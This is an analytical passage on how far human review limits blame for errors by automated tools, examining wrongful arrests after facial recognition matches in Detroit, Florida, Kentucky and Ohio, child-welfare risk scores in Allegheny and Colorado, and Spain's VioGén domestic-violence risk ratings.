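- In an ordinary lineup, they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick is therefore six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of guilt.
- If the software chose the suspect for her looks, they pick her 50% of the time even when she is innocent. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if she is guilty, and the chance of guilt rises from 10% to about 12%.

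When a witness picks the software's match out of a photo lineup, the pick adds little independent evidence, because a resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead the witness. The witness may sound as sure as one who picks a suspect found by other means, so a detective who treats the two picks alike will think he has two pieces of evidence when he has little more than one.

Using a different photo of the same person in the lineup doesn't solve the problem. Williams and Woodruff were both picked from lineups that did this. The search matched the photo on Williams's expired license, and the lineup used the one on his current license. For Woodruff, the search matched a 2019 photo, and the lineup used a 2015 mug shot.

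A lineup after a face search can still be useful, because a witness who met the culprit may remember something that the video did not capture. The driver, who had spent hours with the woman, said he recognized Woodruff, but he had also told police that he had been drinking and might have been drugged. The three Detroit cases can't show how often such lineups go wrong, because if a witness had rejected the software's choice, police would probably have made no arrest and there would have been no lawsuit.

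But the department cannot use the driver's choice to show that the arrest was independent of the match. Woodruff's photo would not have been in the lineup without the match, and the driver most likely picked it because she resembled the culprit.

### Why Woodruff lost her lawsuit

On August 5, 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's claims against the officer, the only remaining defendant. Because a magistrate had approved the arrest, Woodruff had to show that the officer had lied or been reckless about something that mattered to the warrant. Levy found no evidence of this. The officer had not known about the pregnancy, and another detective had chosen the old photo. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the officer had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought leaving this out might have been negligent, but that the difference had many possible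 explanations. She also found that the officer had no legal duty to keep investigating when the officer knew of nothing that proved Woodruff innocent.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup. Woodruff's side had told the judge that it was not adopting the ACLU's argument, so she could not rule on it. She still described the argument at length and called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". She added that the officer would probably have had immunity anyway, because the officer could not have learned from earlier cases that such a warrant might be unlawful. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal (Michigan Public, 2025).

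The ruling clears one officer, who had relied on a witness and then tried to undo the mistake. It doesn't establish that a match and a lineup are enough for an arrest. The department bears more of the responsibility, because its policy let her go straight from the match to a lineup more than three years after the same sequence had led to the arrests of Williams and Oliver. Courts may also become less forgiving. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

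### The 2024 settlement

White tightened the rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. The new rules required police to have evidence from outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to Fortune (2024). Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the settlement's terms, which a court can enforce until June 2028. Detroit did not admit liability.

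The main change is that police may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a face match and a lineup. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence". The standard warning, which in 2019 called for "further investigation", now calls for "further independent investigation". Several other rules directly address what went wrong.

| What happened in the earlier cases | Rule since 2024 |
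|---|---|
| Police went straight from a match to a lineup | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect |
| A contractor who had only seen the video viewed the photos | Only eyewitnesses may view a lineup |
| The contractor knew about the match | Police may not tell a witness about it |
| Detectives who knew which photo was the suspect's were in the room | Whoever runs the lineup must not know |
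| Williams's newer license photo did not match | The lead report must list how many other photos of the person the database holds, and their dates |
| The warrant request did not mention the poor image | The report must include the probe image and its flaws, and go with any warrant request |

The report must also warn that any match is wrong if the culprit's photo isn't in the database. Examiners still need a colleague and a supervisor to sign off on each lead. An officer who breaks the policy can lose their job. Police have to learn about the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

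Searches have since become rare, falling from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the decline to the new policy, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. That is plausible, since a search is less useful when a match can no longer lead directly to a lineup and a warrant. But White's 2023 rules and the bad publicity may also have contributed.

Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60% of the 115 requests in 2020. Examiners may have become more willing to reject every candidate, but nine searches are too few to tell. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counted no searches that violated policy that year up to September 14. The department made this count itself, and it covers searches, not the arrests that may follow them.

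The decline in searches has probably protected some innocent people from false matches. But it doesn't show that detectives now corroborate matches properly, because they have had almost none to corroborate. No one knows how many crimes have gone unsolved as a result of the decline. The Michigan State Police argue that without the software, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive.

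### What a lead-only rule needs

Under Detroit's old rule, a match alone was not grounds for an arrest, but detectives decided what else they needed. The new rule requires independent evidence, so it works only if police can recognize such evidence. They can ask whether they would expect to find the same evidence if the suspect were an innocent lookalike. A witness's choice from a lineup fails this test because the witness may also pick the lookalike. Woodruff's criminal record, which the officer looked up before she requested the warrant, fails too, because the search covered only arrest photos and all 73 candidates had therefore been arrested before.

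Better evidence was available. On the day of the search, police caught a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends. Police could have tested the match without relying on her face by looking for her among his contacts. In the Williams case, Bussa thought the thief had probably robbed other stores, and police had a license plate from those thefts, but nothing tied the plate to Williams.

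Detectives therefore also have to look for evidence against a match. An alibi check would probably have cleared Williams, and a visit to Woodruff's home would have shown that she was heavily pregnant. Without this requirement, an officer can meet the rule by collecting only facts that fit the suspect.

Wessler concludes that police have proved unable or unwilling to investigate matches properly, and that banning police use of the technology is the best answer. He has good evidence that warnings are not enough. Louisiana police got a warrant for a Georgia man based on a match alone, although their agency had promised in its contract with the software company that officers would do further research. But his cases predate Detroit's settlement, which carries penalties and can be enforced by a court, so they don't show that a stricter rule would fail. He also admits he doesn't know whether the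 warnings fail because of trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases or something else.

Known wrongful arrests can't show how well the human checks worked, because they give no error rate. Detroit received or ran 351 search requests in 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, and Woodruff's is the only wrongful arrest known to have come from them. The checks may usually have worked. Other people who were wrongly arrested may also never have learned why police suspected them, since police often don't tell defendants about a face search.

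The department could find out by recording what happened after each lead, but it told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement required it to audit the cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked independent evidence. The audit is complete, but in March 2026 the department could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

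Even a good rule will let some mistakes through, so police need a quick way to correct them. Williams and Woodruff both stayed in custody for hours after officers realized they had the wrong person. An on-call prosecutor with the power to withdraw a warrant could have sent them home the same afternoon.

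## The 2026 facial recognition lawsuits in Florida and Kentucky

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and Florence, Kentucky, had rules that a face match was only a lead. A similar rule in Detroit did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest. Each force still arrested the wrong man after a face search, according to lawsuits the two men have since brought. In response to the Florida case, the sheriff's office that runs a face search system for police across the state stated the sign-off defense. In the Kentucky case, a judge has ruled on whether a match alone can justify an arrest.

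### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The ACLU sets out Dillon's case in the amended complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, filed in July 2026. Its account consists of allegations, some of which quote police records.

Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She said no and called her mother, and he left. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The manager, Brenda Wilson, said she had seen him several times before and called him a "regular customer".

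The officer in charge, Scott O'Connell, looked through booking photos and the county's sex offender registry and found no suspect. He then sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies. On December 15, James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, emailed him the result of a face search, which O'Connell's notes describe as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The ACLU alleges "upon information and belief", meaning without direct proof so far, that Walters did not warn O'Connell that the match was only a lead, or disclose how many other candidates there were or how they scored.

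Dillon worked as a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned him that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell replying that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then asked the police in both cities about the call. Fort Myers police said it sounded like a hoax, and Jacksonville Beach police said it sounded like a scam.

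In January 2024 another officer showed Wilson six photos. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". O'Connell had also requested license plate data on Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days before and after. The plate readers had not recorded either vehicle anywhere in the county. The ACLU alleges that nobody worked on the case for six months after that.

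O'Connell requested a warrant on July 31, citing the 93% match and Wilson's choice. He left out the plate data, Dillon's denial, the scar, the 300 miles, and Wilson's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, in front of his wife, and he spent the night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

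### What O'Connell had to set against the match

The 93% score measures how closely Dillon resembled the man in the footage, not the chance that he was that man. Suppose 30 people in a database score 93% or higher against a poor image. At most one of them is the man in the image, so if nothing else distinguishes them, each has at most about a 3% chance of being him.

Wilson had seen the man in person, so her choice looks like better evidence than the lineup in the Williams case. But the search had put a lookalike in front of her, and her choice conflicted with her statement to O'Connell that the man was a regular. A regular would almost certainly not live 300 miles away. If she was wrong about his being a regular, there was less reason to trust her memory of his face, since it depended on having seen him often.

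The ACLU slightly overstates the plate data when it writes at one point that the query indicated Dillon's vehicles were not in the county. Plate readers record only the cars that pass them. If they would have recorded a visitor's car half the time, finding nothing halves the odds that Dillon drove his own car there, and he could have come in someone else's. The result still counted in his favor, and the judge should have had it. The query also shows that O'Connell knew how to look for evidence that didn't depend on Dillon's face, and he went ahead even though that evidence failed to support the match.

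The department's only written policy on face searches dates from April 2022. It treats results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely the results". It gives no steps for making that determination and no guidance on what counts as corroboration, how good the picture must be, whether a lineup is safe after a search, or what to tell a judge. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably take a lineup to be the department's own determination. The word "solely" creates the same gap here as in the data-protection laws that Green surveyed, because almost any second step meets the requirement, even one that depends entirely on the search result.

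The ACLU blames O'Connell for deliberately hiding evidence and the city for giving him no guidance. Both claims can be true, but each somewhat weakens the other. An officer who knowingly conceals a negative result might do so under a better policy too, and an officer who sincerely believed a lineup was enough is less to blame for relying on it. A vague order does not explain why O'Connell left Dillon's denial out of the warrant request.

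### The Pinellas sheriff's defense

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, a face search system. As of 2022, at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it, and it held more than 38.5 million images, including mug shots and Florida driver's license photos. Dillon's original lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 10, named Pinellas Sheriff Bob Gualtieri as a defendant.

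His office answered that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that an officer who gets a result must investigate independently and establish probable cause by other means. It added that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause "solely based on their photo appearing in a facial recognition photo array". On this view, the system suggests people to investigate, and the officer decides whether to arrest and is liable for that decision.

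Other agencies also placed responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that it was "solely their decision" whether to proceed. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who brought him a face match as probable cause. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Each was right that someone else could have stopped the arrest, but all of them were still responsible for their own part in it.

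The amended complaint of July 13 drops Gualtieri. The ACLU gives no reason, but a change in wording suggests one. In June the lawyers called FACES "the system used in Mr. Dillon's case". In July they called it one of the systems available to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, and added an allegation that the Jacksonville Beach order gives no guidance on results from systems other than FACES. They may have learned that Walters used different software, or realized they couldn't prove he used FACES. They may also have had a tactical reason, since they now quote Gualtieri's office against O'Connell.

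If Dillon's lawyers removed Gualtieri from the case because of the doubt about the software, his best answer was that his system may not have produced the match, rather than that a human made the decision. Either way, the removal was their choice, so no court accepted the sign-off defense in letting him go.

### Whether the defense holds

If the allegations are true, the defense fails as a claim about causation, whichever system Walters used. O'Connell had no suspect when the search result arrived, and nothing else pointed to a man in Fort Myers. Without the search, Dillon would not have been in the photo lineup or named on the warrant.

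The score's contribution to the arrest is less clear. The ACLU says the arrest would not have happened if Walters had not called the result a 93% match, but O'Connell might have done the same with only a name. Kentucky's bail law allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk level, but nothing comparable separates the effect of the score from that of the name in a single investigation.

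The Pinellas office has a stronger case on responsibility. O'Connell had more than seven months between the search result and the warrant request. He could have watched the footage again, asked for older footage of the "regular customer", or checked who had placed the man's order, which the ACLU believes he made online. He could also have dropped Dillon as a suspect. His review was therefore more than nominal, and on these facts he is responsible for the arrest.

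But the statement goes too far if it means that he alone is responsible. Walters is also to blame if he passed on a result from a poor picture as a "93% match" with no warning. The city gave its officers a rule without saying how to follow it, and the ACLU alleges that no supervisor reviewed the warrant request. The FACES training materials leave the user to decide whether two faces match, without a minimum score or a method. The ACLU of Florida also alleged in June, on information and belief, that the Pinellas office does not audit the system's accuracy or how other agencies use it, but the July complaint does not include that allegation. If FACES did produce the match and the allegation is true, the office relied on a human check without finding out whether officers did it.

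Gualtieri's office also describes the case inaccurately, because O'Connell relied on Wilson's choice as well as the search result. A better criticism is that her choice was not independent of the search. An officer who followed the sheriff's statement could think that a lineup had solved the problem.

The rule in Waters's remark about kicking people out of his office is sound, but his own deputies do not seem to have followed it. They arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for auto theft after a false match and a photo lineup, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a botched investigation by Waters's officers also led to the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man she calls Nick. Repeated failures in one office make it harder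 to treat each as a single officer's lapse.

Punishing the officer would also leave the search system unchanged. The ACLU believes that Dillon's photos are still in the database that produced the false match. An earlier face search led a deputy in his home county to name him as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023, months before the incident at the McDonald's. Another officer's search could return his photo again, and that officer might not check the result more carefully.

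Dillon's suit depends on the Constitution's protection against arrest without probable cause, not on a rule about automated decisions like those in data-protection law. A court will therefore treat the face match as evidence and ask what officers did with it. Under federal civil-rights law, a public body is liable only if the person suing proves that its own policy or practice caused the violation. An officer's decision doesn't automatically protect his agency from such a claim.

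### The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued Ryan Kilmer, the Florence detective who identified him, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Florence's policy allowed facial recognition matches to be used only as leads, and Osorio alleges that Kilmer did not adequately verify the match.

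On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, which draws on a Reuters report, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer, for now, qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier law clearly made their conduct illegal. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not met that standard.

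Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish any. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer can still dispute the facts, and he can raise immunity again after the evidence has been gathered.

The decision seems to conflict with Judge Levy's view in Woodruff's case that the officer would probably have had immunity, but the cases differ. Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. In Detroit, a victim had also picked Woodruff from a lineup, while Osorio says Kilmer had only the match. A detective with a match and a lineup could still cite Levy's ruling, although neither decision binds other courts. O'Connell is in this position, except that he is also accused of hiding evidence that Dillon was innocent.

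Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained "how he arrived at the conclusion" that the man at the bank was Osorio. This is a but-for test, but it covers only what would have happened if Kilmer had been more candid. Meredith did not decide whether the software caused the arrest, and his test does not address what would have happened without it.

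The judge attributes the conclusion to both the software and the detective. He calls it a "conclusion by AI" in one passage and writes that the detective arrived at it in the other. The second description is more accurate, because a face search ranks people by resemblance and cannot conclude that anyone has committed a crime. Meredith did not need to choose between them, because Osorio had sued the detective. If the match was the only thing that connected Osorio with the check, then the match and Kilmer's decision to rely on it were both causes of his arrest. A vendor could cite the ruling to show that officers are responsible for what they do with a match, but not to show that the match did no harm.

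### What the judge who signs a warrant knows

A warrant makes the sign-off defense sound stronger because a judge, as well as an officer, has decided that the evidence is good enough. But the judge usually has only the officer's written account and cannot question a facial recognition search that the account omits.

On February 14, 2024, someone robbed and shot a man on a street in Cleveland, Ohio, and he later died in his apartment. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police sent footage from a nearby convenience store, showing a person who matched the suspect's description, to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among law enforcement agencies. The center ran a face search with Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 70 billion images collected from the internet.

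The search returned at least eight photos, of several people. Each page of Clearview's results carried a warning that they were only leads, according to a brief that the ACLU and other groups on the defense side filed with the appeal court in *State v. Tolbert*. The groups say the fusion center called the result a "likely match for Qeyeon Tolbert" based on similar facial features. By their account, the detective then wrote in his request to search Tolbert's home that police had "received an identification" of the suspect from the fusion center, and didn't mention facial recognition, the other candidates or the warning.

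A judge approved the search of Tolbert's home, and police charged him with murder after finding evidence there. When the prosecution disclosed the facial recognition search, Tolbert's lawyers challenged the warrant. The trial judge called the identification "admittedly unreliable" and suppressed the evidence, barring its use against him. Prosecutors appealed in 2025 (the case number is listed on NACDL's *State v. Tolbert* page) and again in 2026. The second appeal was still pending when the ACLU filed its brief that April.

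The legal test in such cases resembles the one in *Loomis*. If an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, a court removes the false statement and asks whether the rest of the application would still justify the search. That kind of test can miss a score's effect on the length of a sentence, but it works better for a warrant. The judge decides whether the evidence meets a fixed standard rather than choosing from a range, so removing the match shows fairly directly whether the warrant depended on it.

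Unlike in Dillon's case, nobody has shown that the search in Tolbert's case found the wrong man. The trial judge ruled on how police got their warrant, not on whether Tolbert is guilty. Suppressing the evidence may therefore lead prosecutors to lose a sound case, which is a real drawback of making police disclose their methods. But the judge who signed the warrant could not know whether the match was right, and police had withheld the facts the judge needed to question it.

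Dillon's warrant shows that mentioning the search is not enough either. The judge knew about the search but had only the 93% figure, without the poor picture or any other candidates to weigh it against. O'Connell also described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters", which made the lineup and the search look like two separate identifications. Detroit's settlement deals with this by requiring officers to attach the picture and a description of its flaws to any warrant request.

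A judge's approval can make the officer's decision harder to challenge, as it did in Woodruff's lawsuit. If the judge lacks the facts needed to refuse, the approval helps protect the officer legally but does little to protect the suspect. The judge carries little of the blame in that case, because it isn't the judge's fault that the review was nominal.

Undisclosed searches also make it harder to establish what role facial recognition played in an arrest. The Washington Post obtained records from police in 15 states on more than 1,000 investigations that used the software, and reported in October 2024 that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about its use. Someone who later reads the file from such a case will find a lineup, a detective's statement and a judge's signature, and may think the software played no part in the arrest.

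### Counting wrongful arrests

The number of known cases keeps growing. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Angela Lipps filed on September 15 against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck. Lipps, 50, spent nearly six months in jail after a face search linked her to bank thefts in Fargo. She says she had never been to North Dakota and that police pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time. She is seeking $10 million.

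In April 2026, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counted 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. By June the ACLU's count was 15, including Dillon. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the person the software wrongly matched from a set of photos. The list in Dillon's amended complaint does not include Osorio, and Payne's report on Nick came out later, so the total is probably at least 17.

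The Washington Post's January 2025 investigation looked at whether police corroborated a match before arresting someone. It is the basis of the AI Incident Database's entry on eight arrests. Its findings are not an error rate and should not be added to the ACLU's count. An officer who arrests someone on a match alone has skipped the human check even if the person turns out to be guilty.

Both kinds of evidence miss people who never learned that a face search had led police to them. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville deputies arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, maintained that FACES had produced a false match, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it. The known cases are also probably those where innocence was easiest to prove. Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, and at least four others on the ACLU's list, including Lipps and Richardson, lived in a different state from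 the police who wanted them. An innocent person who lives near the crime and was home alone at the time has a much harder time clearing their name.

But the counts leave out every search that helped police arrest the right person. They also can't show how often searches go wrong, because nobody knows how many arrests follow them. The ACLU of Florida says FACES is used for more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. If one search in a hundred led to an arrest, and 1% of those arrests were of the wrong person, that system alone would produce about ten wrongful arrests a year. These rates are invented, but they show that even a low error rate could produce many more victims than the 17 or so whose names are public.

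The counts also omit false matches that never led to an arrest because a detective checked the candidate's whereabouts or looked closely at a scar, then dropped the lead. Such cases would be the best evidence that human review works, and there may be many of them.

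## Allegheny County and Spain: whether staff catch wrong scores

Police departments don't record how many false matches their detectives check and drop, but a similar record exists for child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Because of a software fault, the staff who decide which families to investigate there saw wrong risk scores. Their decisions in those cases are some of the best evidence for the sign-off defense.

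### The fault in the Allegheny score

When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses records on the children and adults involved, including earlier reports, criminal cases and welfare benefits, to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be reported again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the case also gets the label "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

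The fault made some database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown on screen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off. The study covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the county began using the tool, excluding those the law required it to investigate.

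Among referrals with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low (for example, a 13 that should have been an 18) and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. The screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all families with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those who had it by mistake.

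Investigators' findings support these choices. Among the families they visited with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners had heard the caller, and they could open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had wrongly counted zero. They could judge the family on this other evidence without knowing that the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the county had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who have always worked with it would do as well.

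The study has a weakness that could make the screeners look better at catching wrong scores than they were. Some scores changed on recalculation because the records had changed, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation prompted the change, the "correct" score would include something the screener could not have known. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

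The tool still seems to have influenced decisions. Before it arrived, screeners investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the label. Afterward they investigated 71% of such families, although the overall investigation rate stayed near 45%. They investigated these high-risk families about equally often whatever score they saw, so the displayed score is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Having the tool may have made them read the records more carefully.

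The factual claim remains unsettled for a family the county investigated after a false "mandatory" label. Nobody can reconstruct which earlier families the fault would have mislabeled, so there is no record of how screeners treated similar families without the label. The defense is stronger on responsibility because the screeners had the correct records and used them often, though the county is still responsible for the fault.

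### A score that changed decisions without raising agreement

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a randomized trial of 4,681 referrals in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

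Children in the families with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams had shifted investigations toward children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score made it easier to search through a family's history, so the teams could give more attention to recent changes.

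The study is part of a research program led partly by the tool's developer, but neither the developer nor the social workers control the hospital records the study uses as a measure.

The result is a problem for the sign-off defense, even though it reflects well on human judgment. The staff clearly did not just follow the score, and an agreement rate could have missed its influence completely. But the number of investigations stayed the same, so each family visited because of the score took the place of another. If a child in one of the displaced families was later hurt, the score could have been a cause, even though it had recommended nothing and a team had made the decision.

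### How VioGén rates the danger to a woman

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as whether he used a weapon, whether he has threatened suicide and whether she has said she wants to leave him.

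The system adds up a weight for each indicator that is present and converts the total into a risk level. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for a version that police used until 2019:

| Total | Rating |
|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Negligible |
| Up to 21.886 | Low |
| Up to 34.715 | Medium |
| Up to 45.284 | High |
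| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The designers chose these cut-offs partly to miss few repeat attacks and partly to match the resources police had for protecting women. A "low" rating therefore reflects both an estimate of danger and a judgment about how much protection police can provide.

Officers may raise the rating but not lower it. Each level comes with a set of protective measures, from occasional calls to round-the-clock protection, so an officer who leaves the rating unchanged also decides the minimum protection the woman will get.

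### The 95% figure

Critics often point out that officers keep the system's rating 95% of the time. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also trace it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore covers decisions from 2014 or earlier, when police used an older form. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the same figure to officials, who may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one.

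Eticas infers that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". That may be true, but the figure doesn't show it. An officer who thinks a rating is too high can't lower it, so his disagreement counts as acceptance. Officers also fill in the form themselves, and one who already believes a woman is in danger may be more likely to record "extreme jealousy", in which case the rating reflects a judgment he had already made. And as in Dane County, the agreement rate doesn't show how often officers would have chosen the same level without seeing the system's rating.

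The other 5% still represents many cases. Police had made more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments by January 2025. If officers raised the risk level in 5% of them, they disagreed with the system about 356,000 times.

Officers could write down their own rating before they see the system's, as Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggested to The New York Times. The share of cases in which they then switched would directly estimate the system's influence, and no woman would lose protection. Hiding the system's rating from some officers would be hard to defend, because a woman's safety may depend on it.

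Researchers could compare women just above and below a cut-off to see how much the rating changes their protection and their chances of getting a restraining order. The ministry could also release a log of the answers that officers changed after seeing a rating, because officers can edit the form to raise or lower the rating without appearing to override the system. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences police or courts.

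### Lobna Hemid

On January 11, 2022, near Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband, Bouthaer el Banaisati, smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. According to The New York Times, VioGén rated her at low risk, police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband left custody the next day.

A few days later Hemid won a restraining order. Her family and friends say he moved to within 500 meters of her home and kept threatening her. Seven weeks after the beating, he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death and killed himself.

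Police have not released the form, so it isn't clear whether the answers were incomplete or the weights were wrong. It's also possible that neither was at fault, since about 14% of women whom VioGén rates at low risk report further harm. But police could have learned more. Neighbors had heard Hemid's screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, yet both say that police never interviewed them. A police report notes that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home.

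The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* states that the rating "reportedly led to inadequate protection". This is plausible, because a higher rating would have brought more protection, possibly including patrols and checks on her husband's movements. The claim would be wrong only if the officer would have judged the danger low anyway. Whether patrols would have saved her life is a separate question that can't be settled from the public record.

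The rating may also have influenced people who had no part in approving it. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". His account is secondhand, but in an earlier case from 2016, a judge near Seville cited a "negligible" rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record when refusing Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

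Spain's interior ministry says that VioGén assists officers, who make the decision. Its guide for police, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the assessment as a help to the professional who decides. But when The New York Times asked about the killings, the ministry defended the system itself, saying that homicides are too rare to predict accurately and that it is an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. VioGén can only have had that effect if its ratings change what police do.

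The ministry has a point about responsibility, since Hemid's officer could have raised the rating and police could have spoken to the neighbors. But the ministry chose the questions and the cut-offs, and it designed a process in which the system's rating stands unless an officer changes it. Unions say there are too few trained officers and that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 women. If that was true at Hemid's station, the review may have been little more than a formality.

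In February 2025, a woman named Lina, whom VioGén had rated at medium risk, died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner. A police chief inspector in Malaga conceded that the system sometimes fails but told the BBC that "the only guilty party is the person who killed Lina". Even if that is true, a higher rating might have protected her.

The newspaper also found that, of 98 women who were later killed, VioGén had rated 55 (56%) at negligible or low risk. In 2024, about 83% of all active cases were at those levels. The two figures cover different years, but they suggest that women with higher ratings were in more danger. This gives an officer a reason to trust the ratings, even though many of the women who are killed had low ones.

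### What changed in 2025

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new version, VioGén-2, on June 30, 2025. It abolished the "negligible" level, which the ministry admitted was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that some women rated at that level later suffered. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme, and police must apply the measures assigned to each.

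The new protocol states that the officer supervises and makes the final decision, whether or not he agrees with the system. But he can still only raise the rating, and only on evidence that the form's indicators don't reflect. If a rating is too low, the ministry can truthfully say that the officer could have changed it. The sign-off defense fails when the rating is too high, because he had no power to lower it.

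Police must complete a rating before the woman leaves the station, but they have up to 72 hours to revise it with information from other people. A woman rated low-risk who then gets a restraining order, as Hemid did, must have a new assessment within 15 days of the first. On that schedule, police would have reassessed Hemid's case about five weeks before her death, but this would have helped her only if they had learned by then what her husband was doing.

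According to the protocol, VioGén-2 also does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as it runs. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay and colleagues at the University of Valencia, 2025) concludes that VioGén falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI because it does not adapt. That reading is open to doubt, since the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. If it is correct, the Act's duty to report serious incidents would not apply to a case like Hemid's, whoever made the decision.

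### Two scores for the same applicant

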